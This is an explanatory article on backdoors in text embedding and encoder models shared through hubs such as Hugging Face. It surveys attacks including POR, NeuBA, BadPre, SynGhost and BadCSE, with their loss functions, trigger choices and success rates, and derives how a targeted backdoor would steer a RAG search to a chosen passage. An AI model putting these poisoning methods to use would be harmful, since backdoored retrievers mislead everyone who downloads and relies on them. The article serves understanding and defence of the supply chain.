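# Backdoored text embedding models inherited through public model hubs

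## How text embedding models are built, shared and used for search

A text embedding model is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Search engines and chatbots that answer from a company's own documents use these models to find passages that answer a question, even when the two share no words. Training a good model takes a lot of data and computing time, so organisations commonly download one from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish and download checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training.

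This sharing creates a security problem. Whoever trains or alters a model can plant a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular word or phrase. A backdoor in one popular checkpoint could reach every search system built on it, including systems whose owners have vetted every document. Researchers have built backdoored models in the laboratory, but there is much less evidence that anyone has spread one through a hub.

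### One question through a dense retriever

Suppose a museum's chatbot answers questions using three short passages. Before visitors ask anything, the system uses an embedding model to convert each passage into a vector and stores it in an index. When a visitor asks whether the museum opens on Sundays, the same model converts the question into a vector too. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three entries are enough to show the arithmetic.

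| Text | Vector | Cosine similarity with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question: "Are you open on Sundays?" | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | |
| Passage A: opening hours | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| Passage B: ticket prices | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| Passage C: history of the building | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

The last column holds the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

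The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. For passage A, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96 and both lengths are 1, so the score is 0.96. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020), which introduced the DPR retriever, uses only the numerator, which gives the same score when all the vectors have length 1.

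A dense retriever ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's vector and returns the top few. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system then gives those passages and the question to a language model, which uses the passages to write the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and computed one vector per chunk with an encoder (a network that turns text into vectors) based on BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google. During training, they retrieved five or ten chunks per question, using an index that finds approximate nearest vectors without checking all 21 million.

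Lewis and colleagues initialized their retriever from the DPR checkpoint and trained only its question encoder. They left the document encoder unchanged because updating it would have meant recomputing the index, so every document vector in their system came from weights trained for an earlier project.

The retrieved passages strongly shape the answer but do not fully determine it. On one set of questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, a system still got 11.8% right by using what its language model had learned in training.

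### The contrastive loss

BERT produces one vector per token (a word or a fragment of a word), while a retriever needs one for the whole text. Yao, Wang and Zuccon (2025), in *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning*, studied retrievers that produce this single vector in three ways, known as pooling methods: some take the vector of a special token at the start, some average the vectors of all tokens, and some take the vector of the last token. Even with pooling, BERT needs further training to work well for search, because it learned by guessing missing words, which does not teach it to match questions with their answers. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes contrastive training on top of an existing language model as the dominant method.

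Contrastive training works on text pairs, two texts treated as matching, such as a title and the body beneath it. The usual loss, InfoNCE, looks like this for *n* pairs:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{\cos(q_i,p_i)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q_i,p_i)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\cos(q_i,p_{ij}^-)/\tau}}$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of the *i*-th question, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of its matching passage, and the vectors *p<sub>ij</sub><sup>−</sup>* belong to non-matching passages, called negatives. The numerator grows with the similarity between the question and its matching passage. The denominator is the numerator plus the corresponding terms for all the negatives, so the fraction is the matching passage's share of the total, between 0 and 1. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this share, which is near zero when the share is close to 1 and large when the share is small. Training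 adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes those of non-matching texts apart.

Most negatives don't have to be collected separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, processed 32,768 pairs at a time and used the passages from the other pairs in the batch as negatives for each question. Later stages often add "hard" negatives, which are passages that look relevant but are not.

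The remaining symbol, τ, is the temperature, which *Jina Embeddings 2* (2023) describes as a constant that influences how the loss weighs minor differences in similarity. In the museum example, if A is the correct match, its share at τ = 1 is only 0.44, although it is clearly the best passage. The share rises to 0.96 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues chose, it is 1 to a dozen decimal places, which leaves nothing to correct. If B's score is raised to 0.95, just under A's, A's share falls from 0.44 to 0.39 at τ = 1, but from almost 1 to 0.73 at τ = 0.01. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on wrong passages that score almost as high as the correct one. Recent models also use low temperatures, such as 0.02 in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) and 0.05 in *Yalda-Embedding* (2026).

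Training pulls together the embeddings of any pair labeled as a match in the data, whether or not the texts really match. Someone who controls the data or the training run can therefore label a passage they choose as the right one for every question that contains a trigger.

### From general encoder to derivative model

E5, a model family that Wang and colleagues built at Microsoft, is a simple example of the production chain. They started from published general encoders, BERT and a smaller relative called MiniLM. They mined 1.3 billion text pairs from the web, trained a first model on that noisy collection, and used it to filter the collection down to about 270 million pairs. Contrastive pretraining on those pairs took two days on 64 GPUs for the largest version. They then trained the models for retrieval on three much smaller labelled datasets, using hard negatives and, as an extra target,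 relevance scores from a stronger "teacher" model.

Both training stages improve search performance. On BEIR, a collection of search benchmarks, the mid-sized E5 model averaged 42.9 after the first stage and 48.7 after the second. The keyword method BM25 scored 41.7.

Newer embedding models depend on more upstream models than earlier ones did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, started from Alibaba's Qwen3 language models. They used Qwen3-32B to write about 150 million text pairs for the first training stage, and used about 12 million of these again in the supervised stage. They then merged several checkpoints from the fine-tuning run into one and released the result under an open licence. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's newest open embedding model. Its text component begins as a pretrained Gemma 4 model, and early training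 consists almost entirely of matching the vectors that a larger closed model, Gemini Embedding 2, produces for the same texts. Its audio encoder is a bit-for-bit copy of the one in Gemma 4.

Users can run a checkpoint from a hub as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. They can also publish the result as a derivative model, which is a checkpoint made from another by fine-tuning, compression or merging. For example, *Yalda-Embedding* is a derivative Persian search model whose training started from the weights of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which was itself trained from a Qwen3 language model. Anyone who downloads the Persian model relies on at least three rounds of training by two different groups.

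| Link in the chain | Who could insert a backdoor | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| General encoder or language model | Its developer, or anyone who republishes an altered copy | Developers of every embedding model that starts from it, and their users |
| Text pairs for contrastive pretraining | People who can write to the mined sites; whoever controls a model that writes or filters the pairs | Every model trained on that dataset |
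| Contrastive and supervised training | The embedding model's developer, or a contractor who runs the training; possibly the maker of a teacher model | Everyone who downloads the checkpoint |
| Publication on a hub | The account holder, or an intruder who takes over the account | Everyone who downloads from then on |
| Fine-tuning by the user | An insider, or the supplier of the fine-tuning data | That organisation's own system |
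| Republication as a derivative | The derivative's publisher | The derivative's users, on top of anything already in the parent |

The right-hand column lists who receives the altered weights or data. Experiments have to show whether the backdoor still works after later training, and the ordinary behaviour of retrievers gives only a hint. Yao and colleagues compared three retrievers with the models they were trained from, testing how well a simple classifier could pick the relevant passage from each model's internal vectors. For DPR, retrieval training did not improve the classifier's results and mainly changed how strongly existing neurons respond. For a retriever built on the language model Llama, the results were far better than for the original model from the middle layers onward. None of these models had a backdoor, but the DPR result shows that a model can keep much of what it inherited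 through a full round of retrieval training.

### Backdoor, trigger and the two numbers that describe an attack

A backdoored retriever changes the vectors it produces for certain questions but leaves the stored passages and their vectors unchanged. Suppose the museum's model has a backdoor and a visitor's question happens to contain the trigger. The model might then output (0, 0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.8, 0.6, 0). The similarities become 0.64 for the opening hours, 0.36 for the ticket prices and 0.96 for the history of the building, so the visitor gets the passage about the building's history.

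That backdoor is specific to retrieval, because it steers questions towards a certain passage. A task-agnostic backdoor makes the encoder output a vector that the attacker chose in advance whenever the trigger appears, whatever the rest of the text says. The attacker does not need to know whether the model will later be used for search, spam filtering or sorting customer complaints. This kind of backdoor therefore suits an attacker at the start of the supply chain, who cannot know what others will build.

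Two measurements appear throughout the literature. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If 100 visitors use the trigger and 90 of them get the attacker's passage as the top result, the rate is 90%. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants both to be high, since a model that searches badly will not attract users.

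In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) trained an E5-based retriever to fetch unhelpful passages whenever a question contained the word "author". They then tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions need evidence from several documents, and scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. F1 was 55.5 with the original retriever, while the backdoored one scored 54.0 on clean questions and 25.6 on those containing the trigger word. Someone who ran an ordinary quality test before adopting the model would have seen a loss of 1.5 points.

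An attack's success rate depends on how success is counted. In the same study, a language model searches several times per question. For an attack that promotes one chosen document, Xu and colleagues count both the questions where that document turns up in at least one search and those where it turns up in every search. A success rate also means little without its baseline, which is how often the same passage would have come up without the attack.

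### Poisoned documents and malicious files

Most research on attacking RAG concerns the searched collection rather than the retriever. In these attacks, the attacker adds a document they wrote to the collection and relies on an uncompromised retriever to find it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks. It puts 42 under poisoning of the knowledge source and five under manipulation of queries, ranking or the retriever, and only two of those five compromise the retriever itself. The count understates the work on backdoored models, because the survey leaves out attacks that do not run through external knowledge and files at least one backdoored retriever under poisoning.

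Poisoning a document collection and backdooring an embedding model require different access. To poison a collection, the attacker must be able to add text to it, which is easy if the system indexes the open web and hard if it indexes a curated set of technical manuals. A backdoored model requires only that the victim download it. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, the victim's documents stay clean, and the attacker can promote a genuine document already in the collection. Some attacks combine the two methods, using a trigger in the retriever that leads to a planted passage. Checking the documents would catch the planted passage but not the backdoor in the model.

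A model file can also carry the same risk as other downloads, since some checkpoint formats can include program code that runs when the file is loaded. The backdoors described here are in the values of the model's weights and involve no such code, so a malware scanner that looks for hidden programs won't detect them.

### Why a model is hard to replace once it is in use

A search system compares each question's vector with stored document vectors, and the comparison makes sense only if the same model produced both. Even two versions of one model can be incompatible. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) tested this with two widely used model families, BGE and GTE. The researchers indexed a collection with version 1.5 of each, then searched it with questions encoded by version 1.5 and by version 1. The two top-ten lists shared 48 to 64% of their entries for BGE and none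 for GTE, whose architecture had changed between versions. Anyone who replaces the embedding model therefore has to re-encode every stored document with the new one.

The same paper estimates that embedding 138 million documents would take more than ten hours on eight high-end H200 GPUs, or cost roughly $166 to $1,079 through OpenAI's paid service, depending on the model. It calls the cost "prohibitive", which seems too strong for about a thousand dollars, but the prices imply documents of about 60 tokens each, so full pages would cost many times more. At the same speed, a million short passages would take around five minutes, and most of the effort would go into testing the new index and switching over to it.

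Several methods are meant to make switching models easier for large collections. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, trains a small mapping that translates the new model's question vectors into the old model's space, so the old index can be kept. The mapping recovered 95 to 99% of the new model's recall, the share of the right passages that a search finds. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that a mapping should instead be compared with the old model left unchanged, because it is worth having only if it does better. In one typical upgrade, a mapping needed 94.7% of the new model's recall to beat the old model, and the best of five kinds reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, a mapping beat the old model for only one pair, by less than half a percentage point of recall.

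Vejendla counted the new model's own top results as correct, while Zhao and colleagues used human judgements of relevance. Vejendla also reports that searching the old index with questions embedded by the new model retained 59 to 72% of recall without any mapping, which is hard to believe for two models whose vectors differ in length. On the evidence so far, Zhao and colleagues' study, which is later and larger, is the better guide.

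Its main conclusion is that reusing the old index only postpones re-encoding the collection. Every method that ends with the old index retired has to encode every document, which takes days of computing on specialised chips when there are hundreds of millions of documents. Window re-ranking, the method that did best in most of the tests, uses the old index to select candidates and the new model to re-score them while the rest of the collection is converted in the background.

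Such a delay does little harm to a company that wants slightly better search, but it is a bigger problem for one that suspects its current model has a backdoor. With window re-ranking, the suspect model would still select the candidates, and with a conventional rebuild, it would still process every query until the new index was ready. To stop using the model immediately, the company would have to fall back on keyword search, which needs no embedding model, until the re-encoding is finished.

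## Experiments on general-purpose encoders: BERT and its relatives

The earliest experiments on inherited backdoors targeted the general encoder, from which later models are built. Around 2020, a typical BERT user put a small classifier on top and fine-tuned both together on a few thousand labelled examples, for tasks such as catching spam or sorting product reviews. The publisher of a poisoned encoder does not know what labels the finished classifier will have.

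In RIPPLe, an attack that Kurita, Michel and Neubig published in 2020, the attacker has to guess what kind of task the model will be used for, find a related labelled dataset and tie the trigger to one of its labels, such as "positive" for a film review. In 2021 three research groups published attacks that do not require this guess, and each group described its own as the first of its kind.

### A fixed vector in place of a label

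A classifier built on BERT usually reads only the output vector of the special token at the start of the text. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to set this vector to a value chosen in advance, such as 768 entries all equal to 1, whenever the text contained the trigger. They called the chosen value a predefined output representation, and later papers refer to the attack as POR.

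The encoder also has to keep working on ordinary text, or nobody would adopt it. Shen and colleagues therefore made two copies of the published BERT model, froze one as a reference and trained the other. For clean text, the loss penalises any difference between the outputs of the two copies:

$$L_{\text{clean}}=\sum_{i}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i)$$

For text with the trigger, the loss pulls the first position towards *V* and holds every other position to the reference:

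$$L_{\text{trigger}}=\mathrm{MSE}(T_0,V)+\sum_{i\neq 0}\mathrm{MSE}(T_i,T'_i)$$

Here *T<sub>i</sub>* is the trained copy's output vector at position *i*, *T′<sub>i</sub>* is the frozen copy's, and position 0 holds the special token. MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between corresponding entries of two vectors. If a triggered text gives (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and *V* is (1, 1, 1), the squared differences are 0.64, 2.25 and 0.01, so the error is about 0.97, and training reduces it towards zero. Without the clean-text loss, the vectors of clean texts would move to *V* as well.

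Neither formula contains a label, so the attacker needs nothing but ordinary text. Shen and colleagues used excerpts from Wikipedia.

The downloader adds a classifier to assign labels. In its simplest form, the classifier multiplies the entries of the vector by learned weights, adds a constant to get a score for each label, and picks the label with the highest score. If all triggered texts produce *V*, they get the same scores and therefore the same label, regardless of their other content. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder, so the actual output is only close to *V*, but the label stays the same as long as the vector remains on the same side of the classifier's boundary.

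The attacker cannot tell in advance which label a trigger will produce, because the classifier's weights do not exist yet. Suppose a spam filter takes vectors with two entries, (*a*, *b*), and flags an email when 0.7*a* − 0.2*b* + 0.1 is above zero. A trigger that makes the encoder output (1, 1) gives any email a score of 0.6, so the filter labels it "spam". A trigger for the opposite vector, (−1, −1), gives a score of −0.4, so the label is "not spam". Two triggers with opposite vectors will produce both labels unless the constant outweighs the rest of the sum.

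For tasks with more labels, Shen and colleagues planted eight or nine triggers at once. In one scheme, nine vectors moved step by step from all −1 to all 1. In the other, they split the 768 entries into three blocks, filled each block with either 1 or −1, and used all eight combinations. An attacker would then query the finished system to learn which trigger leads to which label.

### Results on reviews, tweets and emails

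In the main set-up, Shen and colleagues poisoned BERT with 280,000 text samples, 20,000 for each of nine triggers and 100,000 clean ones. To simulate a user who downloads the model, they then fine-tuned it on 8,000 labelled examples per task and tested it on 1,000 more. Their 12 classification datasets included product and film reviews, abusive posts, spam and news topics. On the tasks where they also tested an unpoisoned model, the poisoned one was about as accurate on clean text.

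A single trigger may not affect the classification of a long text, so the researchers counted how many times they had to insert it before the label flipped. The average was about two. Nine rare words, such as "serendipity", took an average of 2.40 insertions on Amazon reviews and 1.88 on tweets. Less conspicuous triggers were at least as effective. The surnames of mathematicians took 2.01 and 1.39 insertions, and two book titles, "Don Quixote" and "Les Misérables", flipped the label of every test text at the first insertion. With short letter strings as triggers, spam filters took an average of 5.02 insertions on emails from the Enron dataset, compared with 1.53 for IMDB film reviews, which are nearly as long.

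An attacker can choose the model's prediction only if at least one trigger leads to the desired label. Shen and colleagues repeated the poisoning and fine-tuning ten times and recorded the share of a task's labels that the triggers produced.

| Dataset | Number of labels | Nine vectors from all −1 to all 1 | Eight block combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 75% | 95% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% |
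| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% |

Eight triggers can reach at most eight of the nine YouTube labels, or 89%, and on average they reached about six. With 16 triggers, coverage rose to 82%. In a task with many labels, an attacker therefore has a good chance of reaching one particular label, but no guarantee.

The backdoor worked in five more models, including RoBERTa and XLNet, where it took between 1.00 and 3.13 trigger insertions to flip the classification of an Amazon review. It also worked on named entity recognition, in which a model labels each word as part of a name or not. For this task, the researchers trained the output vectors of all the words instead of only the one at the first position, and one trigger cut the accuracy on names from 98.47% to 0%.

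Shen and colleagues built a version of the attack for classifiers that read the average of all token vectors. This is the result closest to embedding models, many of which use the same average. The two triggers needed 1.00 and 1.29 insertions on Amazon reviews, so the attack does not depend on the special token at the start of the input.

The researchers also tested which part of the model contained the backdoor. BERT looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, then processes these vectors through 12 layers. When they combined the clean model's table with the poisoned model's layers, triggered text still produced *V*. The reverse combination gave normal outputs. Inspecting the table alone would therefore miss this attack, although it might catch RIPPLe, which replaces the trigger's entry with a handcrafted one.

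### The comparison with NeuBA

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, had already trained encoders to map triggers to fixed vectors, an attack they named NeuBA. To keep BERT useful, they continued its original word-guessing training on clean text alongside the backdoor training, without using a frozen copy of the model. Their triggers for BERT were six rare mathematical symbols, and they published poisoned models on Hugging Face.

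Shen and colleagues downloaded the published NeuBA model and compared it with their own model, POR, which used the same six symbols as triggers. With the trigger at the start of each text, the average attack success rate was 31.0% for NeuBA and 78.3% for POR. Two NeuBA models that they trained themselves reached 30.6% and 36.1%, so the low figure was not due to one bad upload. In the published NeuBA model, one symbol succeeded on 98.7% of texts and the other five on 6.5 to 29.8%.

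Zhang and colleagues had reported success rates of 92 to 100% for NeuBA on BERT. Part of the gap arises because Zhang's team kept the best result for each label, while Shen's team averaged over all six triggers. The best result is closer to what an attacker could achieve after trying the triggers on the finished system. The average better shows how reliably a planted trigger survives, and by that measure POR was clearly the stronger attack.

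Shen's team also uploaded their poisoned models to Hugging Face, clearly labeled as backdoored. They found that anyone could freely publish or download such a model, and Hugging Face confirmed to them that this was a serious threat. This showed that the hub in 2021 did not stop a poisoned checkpoint at upload. Because the models carried a visible warning, it did not test whether people would adopt one.

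### More training data, frozen encoders and the cost of poisoning

The backdoor weakened when the downloader fine-tuned the model on a lot of data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned one poisoned model on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. Most triggers began to weaken at 128,000 reviews, and the attack no longer worked at 512,000. Repeated training on the same data weakened the backdoor much less. Over 25 passes, the number of trigger insertions needed for the attack rose at first and then levelled off.

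The researchers point out that most classification datasets on Hugging Face have fewer than 100,000 examples, which makes the threat realistic for classifiers. Embedding models are trained on far more examples. The first stage of E5's training alone used more than 500 times as many as it took to neutralise POR. The two kinds of training are too different to compare directly, so only experiments on retrievers can show whether a backdoor survives retrieval training.

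The two teams got different results with common words as triggers. Zhang and colleagues found that triggers worked much less often if they also appeared in the fine-tuning data, under 20% of the time on the Enron emails. Shen and colleagues found that "the" still flipped reviews after an average of 1.72 insertions, even though it appeared 40,124 times in the fine-tuning data. In their experiments, triggers were weaker when they were relevant to the task. "Bad", which matters a great deal in a review, needed an average of 14.8 insertions.

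Fine-tuning on normal text probably had little to correct, because Shen's team poisoned the model with texts containing five copies of the trigger word "the" and found that a few ordinary uses did not activate the backdoor. Common triggers matter for search because ordinary users can set off a backdoor without knowing it, as with the trigger "author" in *Backdoor in the Loop*.

Some users never change the encoder's weights. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, studied prompt-tuning, in which the user freezes the downloaded model and trains only a small set of extra parameters for each task. They tested 72 combinations of attack, model and task. The attack success rate was above 99% in 39 of them, and the lowest rate was 11%. The scoring favoured the attacker, because a text counted as a success if any one of six triggers changed its label. In their fine-tuning tests, the backdoors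 faded as the training set grew. An organisation that runs a downloaded embedding model as it is also leaves the weights frozen, so it gets none of the protection that further training might give.

The same team found that the poisoning takes little computing. On one RTX 3090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, they poisoned RoBERTa-base in under 25 minutes and the larger RoBERTa-large in under 70. The attacker starts from a published model and so doesn't have to train one from scratch, but still has to persuade people to download the poisoned version.

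Defenders can also search for a backdoor's fixed target vector. Wei and colleagues built a tool that looks for output vectors on which many unrelated texts converge. It correctly classified 92.8% of 960 test models, half of them clean. In the two NeuBA models on Hugging Face, it recovered 11 of the 12 planted vectors.

### Triggers tied to wrong words and to sentence structure

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BadPre*, used no target vector. They continued BERT's word-guessing training but replaced the correct answer with a random word in sentences that contained a trigger. The encoder learned to produce misleading vectors whenever a trigger was present. The attack failed when they used antonyms instead of random words, probably because a word and its opposite fit the same contexts.

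BadPre can make a system's answers wrong, but it doesn't let the attacker choose them. Accuracy in classifying film reviews fell from 92.2% to 51.3%, about the same as guessing between two labels. Chen and colleagues also tested tasks other than classification. In answering questions from a given passage, the F1 score fell from about 75 to between 56 and 61. In rating how similar two sentences are, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.88 to between 0.60 and 0.64.

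That similarity task is the closest any of these experiments came to what an embedding model does, but BERT reads the two sentences together and an added layer outputs the score. An embedding model encodes each text separately.

Rare words and symbols are easy to spot when used as triggers. ONION, a filter that removes words that are improbable under a language model, restored the accuracy of models backdoored by BadPre when a text contained one trigger, but it mostly failed when two triggers appeared side by side. *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) used sentence structure as the trigger instead of rare words or symbols. A paraphrasing program rewrites a text to follow one of five grammatical patterns, for example by turning a film review into an "if … then" sentence.

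Like Shen's team, they kept the model's outputs on clean texts close to those of a frozen copy. For triggered texts they used a contrastive loss, the kind of objective used to train embedding models. It pulls the embeddings of texts with the same grammatical pattern together and pushes those of texts with different patterns apart, so the target vectors emerge during training and the attacker does not have to choose them beforehand.

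In a comparison on 17 tasks, SynGhost's average success rate was at least 80% on every task. POR reached that level on 11 tasks, BadPre on six and NeuBA on three. On most of the two-label tasks, all the POR triggers led to the same label, although Shen's design used opposite vectors to prevent this. SynGhost also worked on GPT-style models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters. Newer embedding models often start from language models of that kind.

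These figures probably overstate SynGhost's effectiveness. In the 17-task comparison, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned only the upper layers, which left much of the poisoned model unchanged. Rewriting a sentence can also change a classifier's answer without a backdoor. In a separate experiment, a clean model had a "success rate" of 69% on a question-answer matching task, where SynGhost scored 99%. On a spam dataset the rates were 4% and 100%, which is much stronger evidence that the backdoor works. SynGhost was also less stealthy than the other three attacks on film reviews, where its accuracy on clean text was 87.1%, compared with about 90% for the others and 91.4% for a clean model.

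The attacks differ mainly in the target that the attacker gives the trigger:

| Attack | Trigger | Target of the trigger | What the attacker must know or give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLe (2020) | Rare letter strings | One label of a particular task | Must know the kind of task |
| NeuBA (2021) | Rare symbols or words | A fixed output vector | Learns the resulting label only after fine-tuning |
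| POR (2021) | Words, names, titles or emoticons | A fixed output vector, with a frozen copy as the reference for everything else | Learns the resulting label only after fine-tuning |
| BadPre (2021) | Rare letter strings | Random wrong words in the word-guessing task | Cannot choose the wrong answer |
| SynGhost (2024) | A grammatical pattern | A cluster of output vectors that forms during training | Learns the resulting label only after fine-tuning |

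A backdoor that ties a trigger to a label works less well when the task changes. Shen and colleagues trained RIPPLe, a backdoor of this kind, on sentences from film reviews. On that task, RIPPLe and POR each needed one trigger insertion. On tweets, where the task was to detect abuse, RIPPLe needed 6.27 insertions and POR needed 1.14.

### Why ranking passages is a different problem

None of these experiments ranked passages. Shen's team tested classification and entity labelling, the NeuBA paper tested text and image classification, and BadPre's question-answering task supplied the passage with the question. The results show that a backdoor can pass from a general encoder to a classifier built on it, but they do not show what would happen in a search system.

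A classifier divides vectors into a few large regions, and a triggered text only needs to land somewhere in the right one. A search index, however, may hold millions of passage vectors, and a small shift in the question's vector can change which passage ranks first. If a retriever inherited a POR backdoor intact, all triggered questions would get nearly the same vector and return nearly the same passages, those closest to *V*. The attacker could not know which passages these were when publishing the encoder, so the backdoor could ruin the answers but not promote a chosen document.

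A classifier can learn its task on top of the encoder without changing the output vectors much, but the contrastive training used for embedding models changes the vectors themselves and could alter a backdoor planted earlier. An attacker can avoid this by poisoning the finished embedding model or its contrastive training, as BadCSE, a later attack on sentence embeddings, does.

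## Experiments on sentence embedding models

BadCSE plants a backdoor during the contrastive training that turns a general encoder into an embedding model. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) presented it in *Apple of Sodom* as the first attack on text vectors to work through contrastive learning. They tested it on sentence similarity and classification but not on search, though we can infer its likely effect on a search system from how it changes the vectors.

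### A backdoor inside a real improvement

Chen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a trusted company such as Google publishes a clean encoder. A third party downloads it, improves its sentence embeddings, adds a backdoor in the same training run and publishes the result on a hub such as Hugging Face. The third party does not need to influence the original training.

STS-B is a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Unmodified BERT scores 49.9 on it and the backdoored versions score between 78.5 and 86.2, where 100 means perfect agreement with the order of the human ratings. This improvement gives people a reason to download the poisoned copy, a reason that was missing from the earlier attacks on general encoders. The attacker would still have to compete with honest publishers, because anyone can make the same improvement without a backdoor.

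The training follows SimCSE, a published method for training sentence embedding models. Its unsupervised version encodes each sentence twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time, and treats the two vectors as a matching pair. The supervised version pairs each sentence with one statement that follows from it and one that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues used a million Wikipedia sentences for unsupervised training and about 276,000 labelled examples for supervised training. In both cases they added copies of 10% of the examples with a rare letter string inserted as the trigger.

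### Two targets for the triggered vector

Let *f*(*x*) be the vector of a clean text *x*, and let *x̃* be the same text with the trigger inserted. The two versions of the attack train the model towards different targets:

$$\text{non-targeted: } f(\tilde{x})\to -f(x)\qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } f(\tilde{x})\to f(t)$$

In the non-targeted attack, the triggered text gets the negative of its own clean vector, so (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (−0.8, −0.6, 0). In the targeted attack, every triggered text gets the vector of one sentence *t* that the attacker chooses. Chen and colleagues used "This is simply the most fun you'll ever have with a documentary!" as *t*.

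BadCSE's targeted attack resembles POR, which also maps triggered texts to a fixed vector. BadCSE's target is the vector of a sentence, so someone who publishes a BadCSE model knows roughly what kind of text will lie close to the target. POR's target is a vector of all ones, which need not lie near the vector of any real text.

Altered training data could be enough for the targeted attack, which only changes which texts count as matching. The non-targeted attack requires control of the training run because it flips the sign of a vector during training.

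### What each attack would do to a search

The following is a derivation, not an experimental result. It assumes that the backdoor works perfectly and that the trigger appears in the question but in none of the stored passages. Negating a vector leaves its length unchanged, so

$$\cos(-q,p)=\frac{-q\cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}=-\cos(q,p)$$

The whole ranking of passages is reversed, so if passage A scored higher than passage B before, it now scores lower. With a fixed target, the score becomes cos(*f*(*t*), *p*), which does not depend on the question.

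The museum's three passages show the difference. Suppose the attacker's target sentence is an invitation to buy tickets, with the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8).

| Question | Model's behaviour | Vector | A: opening hours | B: ticket prices | C: history | Top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you open on Sundays?" | Clean | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.36 | A |
| | Negated | (−0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.96 | −0.64 | −0.36 | C |
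| | Fixed target | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.64 | B |
| "How old is the building?" | Clean | (0, 0.28, 0.96) | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.94 | C |
| | Negated | (0, −0.28, −0.96) | −0.22 | −0.58 | −0.94 | A |
| | Fixed target | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.64 | B |

Negation would make search useless for triggered questions. The top ten results would be the ten passages the clean model ranks lowest. These would vary by question, and the attacker could not choose them. The attack would also be fairly easy to notice, since the scores would be far lower than usual. A system that discards passages below a minimum score would probably return nothing.

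The fixed target gives the attacker much more control. The search returns the ticket prices for both questions, with a score that looks normal. If the attacker knows the text of a passage in the collection and uses it as the target sentence, that passage scores 1. Otherwise the search returns the passage closest to the target sentence, which may be irrelevant if the collection has nothing on the subject.

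The results change if stored passages also contain the trigger, because the same model encodes them. Under negation, a triggered passage would rank at the bottom for ordinary questions. For triggered questions, the two minus signs would cancel, so the passage would keep its normal score and usually rank above all passages without the trigger, whose scores are negated. Under the targeted attack, triggered questions and triggered passages would all get nearly the same vector. A planted document containing the trigger could then rank first for every triggered question, whatever the question is about. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) exploits a similar effect. It uses 27 types of grammar error as triggers and trains the retriever to bring questions and unrelated passages closer together when both contain errors.

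### Results on sentence similarity

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on STS-B and SICK-R, another collection of rated sentence pairs. They measured Spearman's correlation between the model's similarity scores and the human ratings, which is 100 if both rank the pairs in the same order, 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and −100 if one is the reverse of the other. For the non-targeted attack, they inserted the trigger into the first sentence of each pair and compared a clean model with the backdoored one.

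| Training | Dataset | Clean model, triggered text | Backdoored model, triggered text | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | STS-B | 79.3 | −71.0 | 189.5% |
| Unsupervised | SICK-R | 66.1 | −56.9 | 186.1% |
| Supervised | STS-B | 85.7 | −82.2 | 196.0% |
| Supervised | SICK-R | 79.6 | −74.6 | 193.7% |

The relative drop is the fall in correlation divided by the clean model's correlation. For the supervised model on STS-B, the fall is 85.7 + 82.2 = 167.9 points, or 196% of 85.7. A drop of 100% would mean that the model's scores no longer correlated with the human ratings. Above 100%, the correlation is negative, and at 200% it would be as strong as the clean model's positive correlation. The abstract's figure of 194.86% is the average of the two supervised results.

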